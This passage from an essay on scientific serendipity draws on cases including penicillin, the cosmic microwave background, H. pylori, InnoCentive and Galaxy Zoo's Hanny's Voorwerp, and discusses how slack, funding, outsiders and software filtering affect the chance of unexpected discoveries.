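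A vaccine trial in 2020 shows how hard it can be to trace a surprising result to its cause. A contractor accidentally supplied some doses of the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine at half strength. The researchers told the regulators, who allowed them to study both strengths. Thompson and Copeland report that a half dose followed by a full dose gave about 90 percent protection, compared with 62 percent for two full doses. They also report that AstraZeneca's head of research called the outcome "serendipitous".

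However, the volunteers who received the half dose were all 55 or younger, and many of them had waited longer for their second injection. The trial's researchers found that a longer gap between doses was associated with better protection and could account for much of the difference. The obvious explanation, that the half dose itself gave better protection, was probably wrong.

### Slack in companies and laboratories

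Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?*, tried to measure how much slack is useful, something case histories can't show. They asked managers in 264 departments of two multinational companies how badly output would suffer if a tenth of everyone's time had to go to unrelated work, and how badly if the budget fell by a tenth. The less harm a manager expected, the more slack the department was counted as having. Across departments, innovation rose with slack up to a moderate level and then fell.

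A simple equation for such a curve is

innovation = a + bS − cS²

where S is slack and b and c are positive. Innovation is highest at S = b / (2c). Below that point, extra slack lets people try more things. Above it, Nohria and Gulati argue, managers become less strict about ending bad projects, and this outweighs the benefit of further experiments.

The study is evidence against both cutting all slack and adding it without limit, but it doesn't help much in choosing an amount, because few organizations could say where they are on the curve. The managers also judged their own departments' slack, and a manager of an unproductive department might report a lot of it because there was little output to lose. Also, most innovations are planned, so a department could innovate well without ever following up a surprise.

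Some companies have rules that give employees time for their own projects, though the stories about these rules are better known than the evidence. 3M has long let technical staff spend about 15 percent of their time on projects they choose, and people often credit the rule with the Post-it Note. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a 3M chemist, was trying to develop a strong adhesive when he made a weak one that peeled off cleanly. Several years later his colleague Art Fry wanted a bookmark that would stay in his hymnal, and he used his 15 percent time to develop one with Silver's adhesive. The rule therefore helped Fry follow up the discovery, but Silver had made it during assigned research.

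Google's founders told investors in 2004 that they encouraged employees to spend 20 percent of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company. They named Google News and one of its advertising products as projects that began this way. Gmail's creator, Paul Buchheit, said Google had assigned him to build an email product, though people often list Gmail as a 20 percent project. Marissa Mayer, an early Google executive, later said it was really "120 percent time", because employees did these projects on top of their normal work. If so, the rule gave employees permission to pursue their ideas but little extra time to do it. Google's story doesn't include a comparison with similar employees who had no such rule.

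The best comparison is between two ways of funding academic science. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, appoints scientists for several years at a time and encourages them to take risks and change direction. It usually renews a first appointment even if early work has failed, and it gradually phases out funding for scientists it does not renew. A standard NIH grant is shorter, funds a particular project and is harder to renew without results.

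In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but did not have HHMI support. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's number of papers by 39 percent, and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent.

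HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. This makes it less likely that HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do well, since the number of weak papers should not have risen in that case. We would also expect more weak papers if people with secure support follow more uncertain leads.

But HHMI did not assign its appointments at random, and its selectors may have seen promise that earlier publications did not show. Its investigators also received more money, so the study cannot separate the effects of the longer period, the tolerance of failure and the larger budget. The study did not record which papers began with a surprise.

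Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated the effects of money and time by asking American academics about hypothetical grants of random size and length. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A five-year grant may not help someone who needs results within two years to keep their job. All the effects on research strategy were small, and most researchers were very reluctant to give up money for a longer grant. Because the grants were hypothetical, the answers are weaker evidence of behavior than the HHMI comparison, but they suggest that longer grants alone would not produce many more risky projects.

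Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu (2015) studied surprises more directly by surveying scientists in Japan and the United States. They found that projects that pursued a question nobody had foreseen at the start tended to produce better papers. But the survey began with published papers, so, like the collections of success stories, it leaves out questions that never led to a paper.

### Time, funding and authority

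"Freedom" in research can mean at least three things: spare time, secure funding, or authority to change the goal. Secure funding lets a scientist spend some of the money on a detour and keep her job and laboratory if the detour fails. Authority to change the goal lets her replace the planned work with something else. Nohria and Gulati's measure combines time with money, and the HHMI appointments combine secure funding with authority.

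| | Spare time | Funding and materials | Authority to change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thomas on Guam** | Yes | Leftover supplies, until he was discharged | Yes |
| **Thomas's first look at the ears** | Little | No more rabbits | Yes |
| **Thomas in 1955** | Yes, because other work had stalled | Enough for 250 rabbits | Yes |
| **Employee with a free-time rule** | Up to a fifth of the week, on paper | A salary, but not always a budget | Only for the side project |
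| **Researcher running a clinical trial** | Varies | Only for the planned trial | No, regulators have to agree |

Thomas had authority throughout, so we can't learn from his case what happens without it. Scott, the master's student whose supervisor cut his observation about the pancreas from his article, is a better example. He had already done the work, so more free time would not have restored the observation.

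The immunologist Ellen Heber-Katz had a milder version of this problem when holes punched in the ears of her mice closed up. According to Scientific American's *Case Closed*, others advised her to pursue it as "an aside". That would have given her some time for it, but she decided to make it her main work. She knew nothing about wound healing, so she went to a meeting on the subject, where an expert told her that holes in mouse ears "absolutely do not close".

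Thompson and Copeland similarly criticize free-time rules for sitting outside an organization's main research. Anomalies usually turn up during assigned work, where the samples, equipment and colleagues needed to check them are often available. An employee who can investigate only on Fridays, as a separate project, may find the sample gone. Thompson and Copeland argue that targeted research probably offers as many opportunities for discovery as curiosity-driven research, and that any difference depends on whether researchers can take the time to pursue a new direction. They give no data for this, but it fits the small and mixed differences that Aslan and colleagues found between targeted and other NIH grants.

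In some kinds of research, there are good reasons to withhold the authority to change direction. If the people running a drug trial could change its goal after seeing the results, they could choose whichever outcome looked best, and many of their discoveries would be due to chance. The usual solution is to record the surprise and test it in a new study, which protects the original trial but requires more time and money.

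Coburn's proposed trial of flexible grants could separate the effect of authority from the effects of time and money if funders gave both groups equal funding for the same number of years. It could also show how many planned results a funder loses by letting scientists change the goal.

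## How an observation reaches someone who can explain it

Lewis Thomas eventually worked out for himself why his rabbits' ears drooped. Many observers could never explain what they noticed on their own, because the explanation belongs to a field they don't know. Jocelyn Bell, for example, noticed the first pulsar but needed colleagues to help rule out other explanations.

*The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) describes the difficulty in terms of abduction, the reasoning that leads from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make it expected. One person may have the fact while another has the hypothesis. The first doesn't know the hypothesis exists, and the second doesn't know there is a fact for it to explain, so neither has a reason to look for the other. They have to meet, correspond or read each other's work. Mixing people from different fields is not enough, because one of them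 must also be puzzled by something.

### Copeland's case against the lone genius

By the early 1930s, the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi had isolated a substance he called hexuronic acid. Joseph Svirbely, an American who had studied scurvy with the scientist Charles King, happened to join Szent-Györgyi's laboratory in Hungary. The laboratory then tested the substance and confirmed that it was vitamin C. Copeland uses this case to argue that the accident in a serendipitous discovery can be a meeting between people, and that picking one event as the crucial one is often arbitrary.

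In *Serendipity and the History of the Philosophy of Science*, Copeland also criticizes accounts that explain a discovery by the discoverer's character, in which a "genius", a maverick or the "right person" sees what others missed. These explanations are usually circular, because the main evidence that someone was the right person is that he made the discovery. She is equally critical of the philosopher Aharon Kantorovich, who treats the scientific community as a "collective brain" that selects ideas without intending to. She replies that individual scientists decide whose observations to take seriously, and can learn to decide differently.

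Copeland makes two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that an observation becomes a serendipitous discovery only once other scientists accept its value, which would make a community part of every case by definition. The second is that communities make more discoveries if they share early results and listen to unexpected people. This is a causal claim, so the definition can't establish it. Her cases make it plausible, but like most collections of discovery stories, they include few communities that did both and still made no discoveries.

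### Penicillin

People usually tell the story of penicillin as one man's, so it is a good test of Copeland's view. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St. Mary's Hospital in London, had already discovered lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down the cell walls of some bacteria, when his nasal mucus killed bacteria on a culture plate. (Yaqub says that a drop fell from his runny nose, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Painting With Penicillin* says he let it drip on purpose to see what would happen.) Blake (2025), in *The Penicillin Myth*, describes how Fleming's team searched for lysozyme from 1922 to 1928 in egg white, snail slime, vegetables and the tears of some fifty species at London Zoo.

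By Fleming's account, he returned from holiday on September 3, 1928, and found mold on a plate of staphylococci, bacteria that commonly infect wounds. The colonies near the mold had become transparent and seemed to be dissolving. Ronald Hare, who worked in the same department, recalled that he and his colleagues only glanced at the plate and "promptly forgot all about it".

The plate cannot have formed quite as Fleming thought. Penicillin stops growing bacteria from building their cell walls, so it has almost no visible effect on a mature colony. In 1944 Margaret Jennings put purified penicillin on fully grown colonies and saw no change. Blake compares two explanations:

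- *Hare's.* The mold and the bacteria landed on the plate at about the same time, Fleming did not put it in an incubator, and a cold spell that began on July 28 let the mold grow first. Hare could reproduce the famous plate if he kept the temperature below 20 °C for four or five days.
- *Robert Root-Bernstein's.* Fleming was testing the mold for lysozyme. His first notebook entry about it, dated October 30, describes a planned experiment in which he grew the mold and then added bacteria. He was surprised when it stopped staphylococci that lysozyme did not affect. The photograph in his paper illustrated this effect and did not show the original plate.

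Blake prefers the second explanation and compares the luck needed for the first to winning the Powerball lottery three or more times in a row. He wildly exaggerates, since cool weeks are common in an English summer and bacteriologists sometimes leave plates out of the incubator. But Root-Bernstein's explanation accounts better for the two-month gap in the notebook, and it requires only that Fleming and his colleagues misremembered a plate some 15 years later. The explanations differ on how accidental the exposure was, but in both, years of work on lysozyme had prepared Fleming to notice what the mold did.

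The mold probably came from the floor below, where C. J. La Touche was growing molds from the homes of people with asthma and had no hood to contain the spores. La Touche also identified the mold for Fleming as a *Penicillium*.

Fleming published his results in 1929, in a paper that barely mentioned using penicillin as a treatment. The paper attracted little attention, according to the student magazine I, Science. Penicillin was unstable, and neither Fleming's assistants nor a group of chemists led by Harold Raistrick could purify it. Fleming kept the mold alive and gave samples to other laboratories, including one at Oxford.

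In 1938 Ernst Chain, a biochemist in Howard Florey's department at Oxford, came across the 1929 paper while reading about antibacterial substances. He had been studying lysozyme and was interested in penicillin because he mistakenly expected it to be a similar enzyme. He discovered that the mold was already growing in his building. Florey found the money and organized the research, and Norman Heatley worked out how to extract the drug. In May 1940 they gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

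The first patient they tried to cure, a policeman named Albert Alexander, improved until the penicillin ran low. BBVA OpenMind's *Fleming and the Difficult Beginnings of Penicillin* describes how the team collected his urine and took it by bicycle to the laboratory to recover the drug. He died anyway, and Florey and Heatley took the problem of mass production to the United States. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, was already testing hundreds of mold samples when an assistant, Mary Hunt, brought in a moldy cantaloupe from a local market. Yaqub says its mold was 3,000 times more potent than Fleming's, though that figure probably includes later improvements to the strain. The find was lucky, but Hunt's colleagues were looking for such a mold and could test it.

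| Person | Contribution | Step |
|---|---|---|
| **La Touche** | Probably the source of the mold | Exposure |
| **Fleming** | Saw the effect, published it and kept the mold alive | Noticing, judging it important, early follow-up |
| **Chain** | Found the paper and studied the chemistry | Judging it important again, follow-up |
| **Florey** | Organized the team and the tests on animals and patients | Follow-up |
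| **Heatley** | Devised the extraction | Follow-up |
| **Hunt** | Found a far more productive mold | Exposure and noticing, within a planned search |
| **Gardner and Duguid** | Saw that growing cells swell and burst, and suggested why | Explanation |

A. D. Gardner, who worked with Florey, made his observation under the microscope in 1940. J. P. Duguid proposed in 1946 that penicillin interferes with the cell wall, and later research largely confirmed it. Fleming, Florey and Chain had received the Nobel Prize in 1945, the year before Duguid's proposal. A case study from the University of Oxford quotes Florey complaining to a friend that newspapers, which rightly called Fleming the discoverer, also implied that Fleming had done all the work leading to penicillin's medical use. Copeland notes that Hunt was given the nickname "Moldy Mary".

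The history of penicillin supports Copeland's view that noticing isn't enough. In 1897 a French student, Ernest Duchesne, described the therapeutic effects of a *Penicillium* mold in his thesis, but his work remained unknown. Copeland argues that Fleming succeeded partly because he was an active laboratory director and teacher. The comparison is imperfect because Duchesne's mold reportedly worked against typhoid bacteria, which Fleming's penicillin hardly affects, so the two men may have observed the effects of different substances.

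But the case also shows that sharing an observation isn't always enough. Fleming's paper was in print and his mold was in Florey's building for years before anyone there used them. Individual observers did matter, since several bacteriologists saw Fleming's plate but only he pursued it.

### Antenna noise and stomach bacteria

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Labs in New Jersey, were calibrating a horn-shaped antenna. Radio engineers express noise as a temperature, and this antenna had about 3.5 kelvins more than Penzias and Wilson could explain. The excess was the same in every direction and in every season. They checked the equipment and removed the droppings of pigeons that had nested in the horn, but most of the excess remained. Edward Ohm, an engineer, had found a similar excess with the same antenna in 1961, but it was within his margin of error and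 he did not pursue it.

Penzias and Wilson had done nearly everything a careful observer can do and still couldn't explain the noise. Then Penzias happened to mention it to another radio astronomer, Bernard Burke. Burke had heard about calculations by James Peebles at Princeton, who thought a hot early universe should have left faint radiation everywhere in the sky. Robert Dicke's group there was building a receiver to look for it. Penzias called Dicke, and in 1965 the two groups published papers side by side, one reporting the noise and the other interpreting it as what we now call the cosmic microwave background.

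Here the expert already had the hypothesis and needed the observation, so the explanation came quickly once the two groups were in contact. Earlier published work had not helped, because neither group in New Jersey knew of it. Yaqub points out that the physicist George Gamow's prediction of such radiation was about two decades old by then. His colleagues Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had estimated its temperature in 1948, at about 5 kelvins.

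Yaqub argues that Robin Warren, a pathologist working outside gastroenterology, was prepared to notice bacteria in stomach biopsies because he routinely examined tissue systematically. But Warren needed patients to find out whether the bacteria mattered. Barry Marshall, who was doing a rotation in gastroenterology, had access to patients and was looking for a research project. According to Yaqub, Marshall first suspected that the bacteria were clinically important after an antibiotic helped a patient with an inflamed stomach.

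Marshall's Australian colleagues in gastroenterology rejected a summary of the work for their 1983 meeting. Microbiologists were more receptive, and he presented the work that year at a conference in Brussels on *Campylobacter*, a group of bacteria that Warren's resembled. An unfamiliar spiral bacterium interested them whether or not it caused ulcers. Copeland cites Paul Thagard's history of the case, which shows how much Marshall's success depended on professional contacts and resources, despite his reputation as a stubborn maverick.

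It took years of trials to show that killing the bacteria stopped ulcers from coming back, so the gastroenterologists were not simply closed-minded. In 1994 an expert panel convened by the NIH recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacteria.

### Do outsiders solve more problems?

Warren and Marshall are only one case. A larger sample comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies post problems they could not solve and anyone may submit a solution for a prize. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) covers 166 of these problems, from 26 firms in ten countries. More than 12,000 scientists expressed interest in solving them, and reviewers judged the submissions without knowing who had sent them. About 49 of the problems (29.5 percent) were solved, according to Lakhani (2006).

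Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who submitted solutions how far each problem was from their own field. People were more likely to win when the problem was further from their expertise. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani treated being a woman as a rough sign of distance from the scientific establishment, and concluded that both technical and social outsiders have an advantage.

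The result does not mean that physicists are generally better at chemistry than chemists. Most of these companies had already tried to solve the problems themselves, so problems that were easy for insiders rarely reached the website. Entrants also chose which problems to attempt. A chemist may submit a routine idea for a chemistry problem, whereas a physicist probably won't bother without a good one. Jeppesen and Lakhani adjusted for this with a statistical model, but such adjustments depend on their assumptions. The women's success also has more than one possible explanation. For example, women who stay in science despite the obstacles may be unusually able.

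Outsiders can be valuable even if each is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a company has 20 chemists who learned the same methods, and those methods have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem. If all 20 would try the same things, the company's chance is still only about 10 percent. If their attempts were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent. Suppose the company then asks 12,000 strangers with different backgrounds, each of whom independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 45 percent.

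Posting a problem works best for a well-defined question with a clear test of success, a condition that Jeppesen and Lakhani also stress. Penzias and Wilson could have described their noise in a paragraph, and any physicist could have checked whether an explanation gave the right temperature. "There are bacteria in these biopsies" is harder to post, because a reader wouldn't know what problem to solve.

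Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, looked for outsiders' influence in tens of millions of papers and patents. They described each one by its contents, such as its problem and methods, and by its context, such as the journals it drew on. Their model learned which of these usually occur together and estimated how likely each new combination was. They counted less likely combinations as more surprising, so a paper that joined distant topics or journals was more surprising than one that applied a familiar method to its usual problem.

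They found that more surprising combinations were more likely to become highly cited. These advances came most often when researchers from one field solved a problem in a distant field and published for readers there. Having a team with people from many fields, or a researcher who had worked in many, mattered less. This fits the idea that F and T often belong to different communities.

However, the data include only published or patented work, so we can't use them to calculate an outsider's chance of success. As with the new categories in the NIH study, a researcher may also have planned an unusual combination from the start.

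### Why people ignore good reports

Outsiders can bring useful knowledge to a field, but they often have low standing in it. The chemist Toby Sommer coined the word "Bahramdipity", after the king in the tale of the three princes, for cases in which powerful people suppress or neglect others' discoveries. In one clear example, the supervisor cut Scott's observation about the pancreas from his article.

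A contributor's low standing can also change how people describe the contribution. In his memoir, James Watson treats his encounter with Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA as luck. Copeland points out that from another perspective, Franklin was a fellow scientist contributing to the discovery. If Watson had expected to learn from her, there would have been less reason to call the encounter serendipity.

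Yaqub suggests that uniform, insular networks may also discourage serendipity because their members reinforce one another's beliefs, and that large collaborations may prefer a steady supply of small papers. He admits that these ideas are hard to test. The 20 chemists above show one way shared beliefs could discourage serendipity without anyone suppressing a result. Colleagues who share an assumption can all agree that a result is an error without checking it independently.

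Yet experts cannot investigate everything that strangers send them. Fleming warned that an extraordinary occurrence is usually "a false alarm that leads to nothing". Choosing what to read by the sender's reputation is quick, but it excludes good reports from unknown people along with the bad ones. Blind review, as on InnoCentive, avoids that mistake, but someone still has to read the submissions.

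### What a report needs in order to travel

The observer has to record enough for someone else to recognize or repeat the observation. The record then needs a way to reach someone who has the relevant expertise and a reason to pay attention.

| | Record | Channel | Receiver | Reason to listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duchesne's mold** | Thesis | Little beyond the thesis | None at the time | None known |
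| **Fleming's mold** | Paper and living samples | Journal and exchange of samples | Chain and Florey | Their interest in lysozyme |
| **Antenna noise** | Months of measurements | A chance conversation and a phone call | Dicke's group | They were looking for the radiation |
| **Stomach bacteria** | Biopsies | Contact within a hospital | Marshall | He wanted a research project |
| **InnoCentive problem** | Written description | Website | Whoever can solve it | A prize or an interesting problem |

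Copeland recommends that scientists publish intermediate results early, since someone else may see a use for them. Early publication leaves a better record of the observation and makes it easier for the observation to reach others. It also gives the observer a better chance of taking part in a later discovery. But scientists have little incentive to publish early if all the credit goes to whoever finishes first, so Copeland supports giving more credit for the earlier steps.

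Publishing an observation early does more to make it available than to get it read. Gamow's prediction and Fleming's paper were both public, but years passed before either reached a suitable reader. More publications also mean more to search through. Reaching an interested expert directly can be much quicker, as it was for Penzias, and some projects deliberately provide a way to do this, such as Galaxy Zoo's forum for volunteers and astronomers.

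## What volunteers have that professional pipelines lack, and the reverse

Kevin Schawinski, a PhD student at Oxford, had sorted 50,000 galaxies by eye, but the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had pictures of almost 900,000. Software could sort galaxies quickly by their light, but it probably left out elliptical galaxies that were still forming stars, which Schawinski wanted to find. In July 2007 he and Chris Lintott put the pictures online as Galaxy Zoo and asked the public to sort them.

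In the task that *Galaxy Zoo* (Fortson, Masters and colleagues, 2011) describes, volunteers took a short tutorial and then labeled each picture "spiral", "elliptical", "merger" or "star/don't know". For a spiral, they also chose the direction of the arms. The task was as narrow as many jobs in a professional pipeline, and it had no button for reporting something odd. But the volunteers sent so much email in the first two weeks that the team set up a forum where volunteers could answer one another's questions. The volunteers also used part of the forum to collect "weird and wonderful" pictures.

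### Hanny's Voorwerp

Hanny van Arkel was a 24-year-old primary school teacher on summer break when she joined Galaxy Zoo. She told Share Astronomy (*Hanny van Arkel*, 2010) that she had heard of it from the website of Brian May, the Queen guitarist, and signed up about a month after it started. About a week later she classified a galaxy called IC 2497 as a spiral. According to Finkbeiner's *The Story of Hanny, So Far*, she was already looking at the next picture when she wondered what she had just seen and clicked back to find a blue smudge below the galaxy.

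In the BBC's tenth-anniversary article *Galaxy Zoo* (2017), van Arkel recalls thinking the blue stuff might be a smudge on the camera. But the tutorial had shown her what to expect, and this "didn't look anything like those on there". The tutorial was meant to teach the task, but it also prepared her a little to notice something unusual. She emailed the team, and on August 13 she posted the picture on the forum and asked what it was. Other volunteers had seen it before her, but Fortson, Masters and colleagues say she was the first to ask.

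The question then went unanswered for months. Bill Keel, an astronomer at the University of Alabama, writes in Galaxy Zoo's *More on the Voorwerp* (2008) that the post had sunk far down the forum by early December, when interest revived. Alex Szalay, another project member, says in Science News's *Galaxy Zoo's blue mystery (part I)* that it did not really catch the scientists' attention until around Christmas. By then forum members had named it Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch for "object".

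The Sloan survey photographs the sky through five colored filters. Keel found that the Voorwerp was almost ten times as bright in one of them as in any other. Starlight is spread across many colors, so most of this light had to come from gas glowing at a few particular wavelengths. The distance to the gas was still unknown. The gas could be a small cloud in our own galaxy, a cloud near IC 2497 or an enormous one in the early universe. To find out, the astronomers needed a spectrum, which separates light by wavelength, and the survey had not taken one.

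Keel emailed friends with access to suitable telescopes, but mostly ended up complaining about the shortage of spectrographs. Working from home, he took pictures by remote control with a 0.9-meter telescope that his university helps run. The pictures narrowed down the wavelength but did not show whether the cloud was nearby or beside IC 2497. The team then persuaded a friend observing with the 4.2-meter William Herschel Telescope in the Canary Islands to take a spectrum on January 8, 2008.

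The spectrum put the Voorwerp at the same distance as IC 2497. Three days later, in Galaxy Zoo's *What's the blue stuff below?* (2008), the team guessed that the cloud was forming stars at a huge rate. Within another week Keel had doubts, because the spectrum included light from neon atoms that had lost four electrons. Removing the fourth electron takes about seven times as much energy as removing hydrogen's only electron, more than newly formed stars normally supply.

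Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo*, report what they learned from six telescopes between January and April, including Swift, a satellite that observes ultraviolet light and X-rays. They considered several sources of energy:

- *Shock waves.* Gas would have to collide at about 400 kilometers per second to produce this light, but velocities within the cloud differed by only about 90.
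- *An active black hole in IC 2497.* It would have to be as luminous as a quasar, but Swift detected no X-rays from the galaxy.
- *The same black hole hidden by dust.* Dust that absorbs so much energy should glow in the infrared, but the galaxy's infrared output was only a seventh to a twentieth of the power required. Gas near the center, about 40 times closer to the black hole than the Voorwerp, was also receiving less than half as much energetic light.
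- *A black hole that has faded.* Light that reaches us by way of the Voorwerp takes a longer route than light that comes straight from the galaxy. The cloud therefore shows how bright the black hole was tens of thousands of years earlier.

Lintott and colleagues preferred the last explanation, a "light echo", but could not rule out dust that blocked the light in almost every direction except toward the Voorwerp. By mid-2008 they had obtained seven orbits of observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope. The resulting paper, by Keel, Lintott and colleagues, is titled *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (2012), which fits the light echo explanation. Van Arkel is a co-author of both papers.

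Of the five steps from accident to explanation, professionals provided the exposure, through the survey and website that showed van Arkel the image. She noticed the smudge and was the first to judge it worth asking about. The astronomers had to make that judgment again in December. After that, only professionals could realistically do the work, and even Keel could not get far until somebody with a larger telescope helped.

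A computer search for extreme colors could have found the Voorwerp before Galaxy Zoo existed, though somebody would have had to separate it from flaws in the images. When Lintott later searched the survey's database for anything with similar colors, he found only such flaws. The cloud also appears on photographs from the much older Palomar Sky Survey.

Whether volunteers could notice the Voorwerp also depended on how the team presented the pictures. To check for bias, the team showed volunteers some galaxies in black and white, and the share of votes for "elliptical" barely changed, from 55 to 56 percent. A designer focused on efficiency might reasonably have dropped the color, which would have made the Voorwerp much easier to overlook. Color may also have mattered for the "yellow balls", clusters of newly forming stars that volunteers found in infrared images on another Zooniverse project.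 One of that project's scientists told Physics Today, for *crowdsourcing platform gets results*, that the yellow balls might never have been identified with a different color scheme.

### How far volunteers can take a follow-up

Volunteers can do some follow-up without a large telescope. They collected more than 250 examples of the Green Peas, small galaxies that look green in the survey's pictures, and noticed their unusually strong oxygen emission before a graduate student, Carie Cardamone, worked with them on a full analysis.

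They could do this because every Galaxy Zoo picture had a link to the survey's other data on that object, including its spectrum if there was one. The team had not foreseen how much volunteers would use the links and decided to provide similar ones in later projects. Two volunteers, Richard Proctor and Julia Wilkinson, started collecting galaxies that did not fit the classification scheme at all, and Proctor built a website for classifying them. Another, Massimo Mezzoprete, learned two programming languages to pull data on overlapping galaxies out of forum threads, and became a co-author of the first paper on them.

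These volunteers had slack that few employees have, because nobody had assigned them anything else. But they could work only with existing data. New observations compete for telescope time, and a strange object that nobody argues for can sit in a catalog for decades, as an astronomer points out in Zooniverse's *What's Interesting?* (2021).

### The advantage of numbers

By the end of November 2007, about 40 people on average had looked at each galaxy, according to the Isaac Newton Group of Telescopes' *The Galaxy Zoo and Hanny's Voorwerp*. Suppose each viewer has a probability p of reporting an oddity in a picture. Each then fails to report it with probability 1 − p, and if n viewers act independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

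P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The values of p below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured p for something like the Voorwerp.

| Viewers | p = 0.02 | p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 40 | 55% | 18% |

If forty viewers each have a 2 percent chance of reporting an oddity, there is about a 55 percent chance that at least one of them will. A single professional would need that same 55 percent chance to do as well.

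The columns also show how much shared instructions can reduce the chance that an oddity gets reported. A tutorial that every viewer reads may lower p, the chance that a given viewer reports the oddity, for all of them. If p falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the project would need about 160 viewers per picture to get back to 55 percent.

A varied crowd is more likely to report a rare object than a uniform crowd with the same average chance per viewer. If each of 40 viewers independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting the object, the chance that at least one does is about 55 percent. Now suppose 39 of them have no chance of recognizing it, while the other has seen one before and would report it 80 percent of the time. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of a report is 80 percent.

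Citizen science volunteers are less varied than the general public. A survey of 3,894 volunteers found that those who took part in several projects were much more likely than the general population to be White and to hold an advanced degree, according to the study's abstract in the US National Science Foundation's paper repository. Volunteers presumably still have a wider range of jobs and hobbies than the members of an astronomy department.

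More volunteers also produce more false alarms. Galaxy Zoo's first phase produced about 34 million classifications. If one in 10,000 had led somebody to ask about a harmless smudge, the forum would have received 3,400 such questions, and an astronomer would have had to find van Arkel's among them. Adding viewers makes it more likely that someone will report an oddity, but the report may also wait longer for an expert to look at it, as van Arkel's did until December.

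### Why Galaxy Zoo dropped its league table

A crowd is useful for discovery only if people take the time to look. For *Managing the Public to Manage Data*, Darch (2014) interviewed 27 of Galaxy Zoo's scientists, software engineers and volunteers, and studied the project's forum and documents. At first the website ranked the ten volunteers who had classified the most galaxies. The team removed the ranking within two months and then credited all volunteers equally.

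According to the interviews, this was because the ranking encouraged people to classify quickly rather than well, and some wrote programs that submitted random answers to raise their position. It also gave everyone else the impression that making only a few classifications wasn't worthwhile. The team wanted many people to do a little each, because one very active person with a consistent bias could distort the results. Having many contributors also helps with unexpected finds, because a hundred people vary more in what they notice than one person looking a hundred times.

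The team also expected that volunteers who took longer over each picture would make more serendipitous discoveries. Darch first describes this as an anticipated effect but later writes as if it had happened. No measurement supports it, and neither does the best-known case, because Van Arkel posted her question about a month after the launch, when the league table may still have been up. The idea is still plausible, because going back to look at a smudge takes time, and someone chasing a place in the top ten has a reason not to do it. The same reasoning applies to a company that pays or ranks its staff by the number of items they process.

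The Voorwerp also brought in more viewers. Volunteers told Darch it gave them hope of finding something themselves, and a team member said news coverage usually produced a surge of classifications.

The team worried less about discovery than about other astronomers' doubts that members of the public could classify galaxies at all. Volunteers agreed with professional catalogs more than 90 percent of the time in most comparisons, although those comparisons used broad categories. Professionals also disagree with one another. When six experts sorted 830 galaxies into finer types, all six agreed on only 1 percent of them. So volunteers were not obviously worse at sorting than the professionals they replaced.

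### When software sorts the images first

Galaxy Zoo had few enough images to show each one to dozens of people. Newer surveys produce far more data, so projects increasingly use software to choose which images people see and how many people see each one. In *Citizen science frontiers* (2019), Trouille, Lintott and Fortson argue that people and software together can classify images better and faster than either alone, but that design choices in such a system can also reduce the opportunity for serendipitous discovery. All three work on Zooniverse, so they have no reason to exaggerate its risks.

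*Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse* (Fortson, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes Supernova Hunters, a project in which software rejects images it rates as unlikely to contain an exploding star and volunteers see only the rest. This saves a great deal of work, but it means volunteers can't report an unknown kind of object that doesn't resemble a supernova, because they never see the image.

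Camera CATalogue, which identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, used to show each picture to five people. Now it stops after two if both agree with the software's answer. This cut human effort by 43 percent while maintaining accuracy. But if each viewer has a 2 percent chance of mentioning something odd in the background, going from five viewers to two lowers the chance that anyone reports it from about 10 percent to 4 percent. Accuracy figures would not show this loss, because they measure only whether the species was identified correctly. The loss may not affect an odd picture that confuses the software or the volunteers, since more people then see it.

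*Gravity Spy* (2023) describes a better arrangement. Volunteers on the project sort bursts of noise in data from gravitational-wave detectors. Beginners get the cases the software classifies with high confidence, which leave circulation quickly, and experienced volunteers get the low-confidence ones. Unfamiliar noise then goes to the people most likely to recognize that it is new, provided the software gives it a low confidence score. If the software puts a new kind of noise in an old category with high confidence, a beginner may be the only person who looks at it.

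Software can also make oddities easier to see. On Muon Hunters, Zooniverse tried automatically grouping similar images and showing each group to volunteers as a grid, so they could classify the images together and pick out any that did not belong. The grid gives even a newcomer something to compare with, as the untreated rabbit did for Lewis Thomas's students. Such designs have had little testing for this purpose. According to *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity*, few studies had examined how machine learning could support serendipity as well as speed and accuracy.

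### An open question for 2,000 volunteers

Mantha, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Citizen Scientists' Eyes*, directly compared what people and software find unusual. They trained a neural network on 250,000 pictures from the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii until it could generate similar ones. They then had it reproduce each of 1.5 million pictures. The network should reproduce common kinds of galaxy well and rare kinds badly, so they used the size of its error as an anomaly score.

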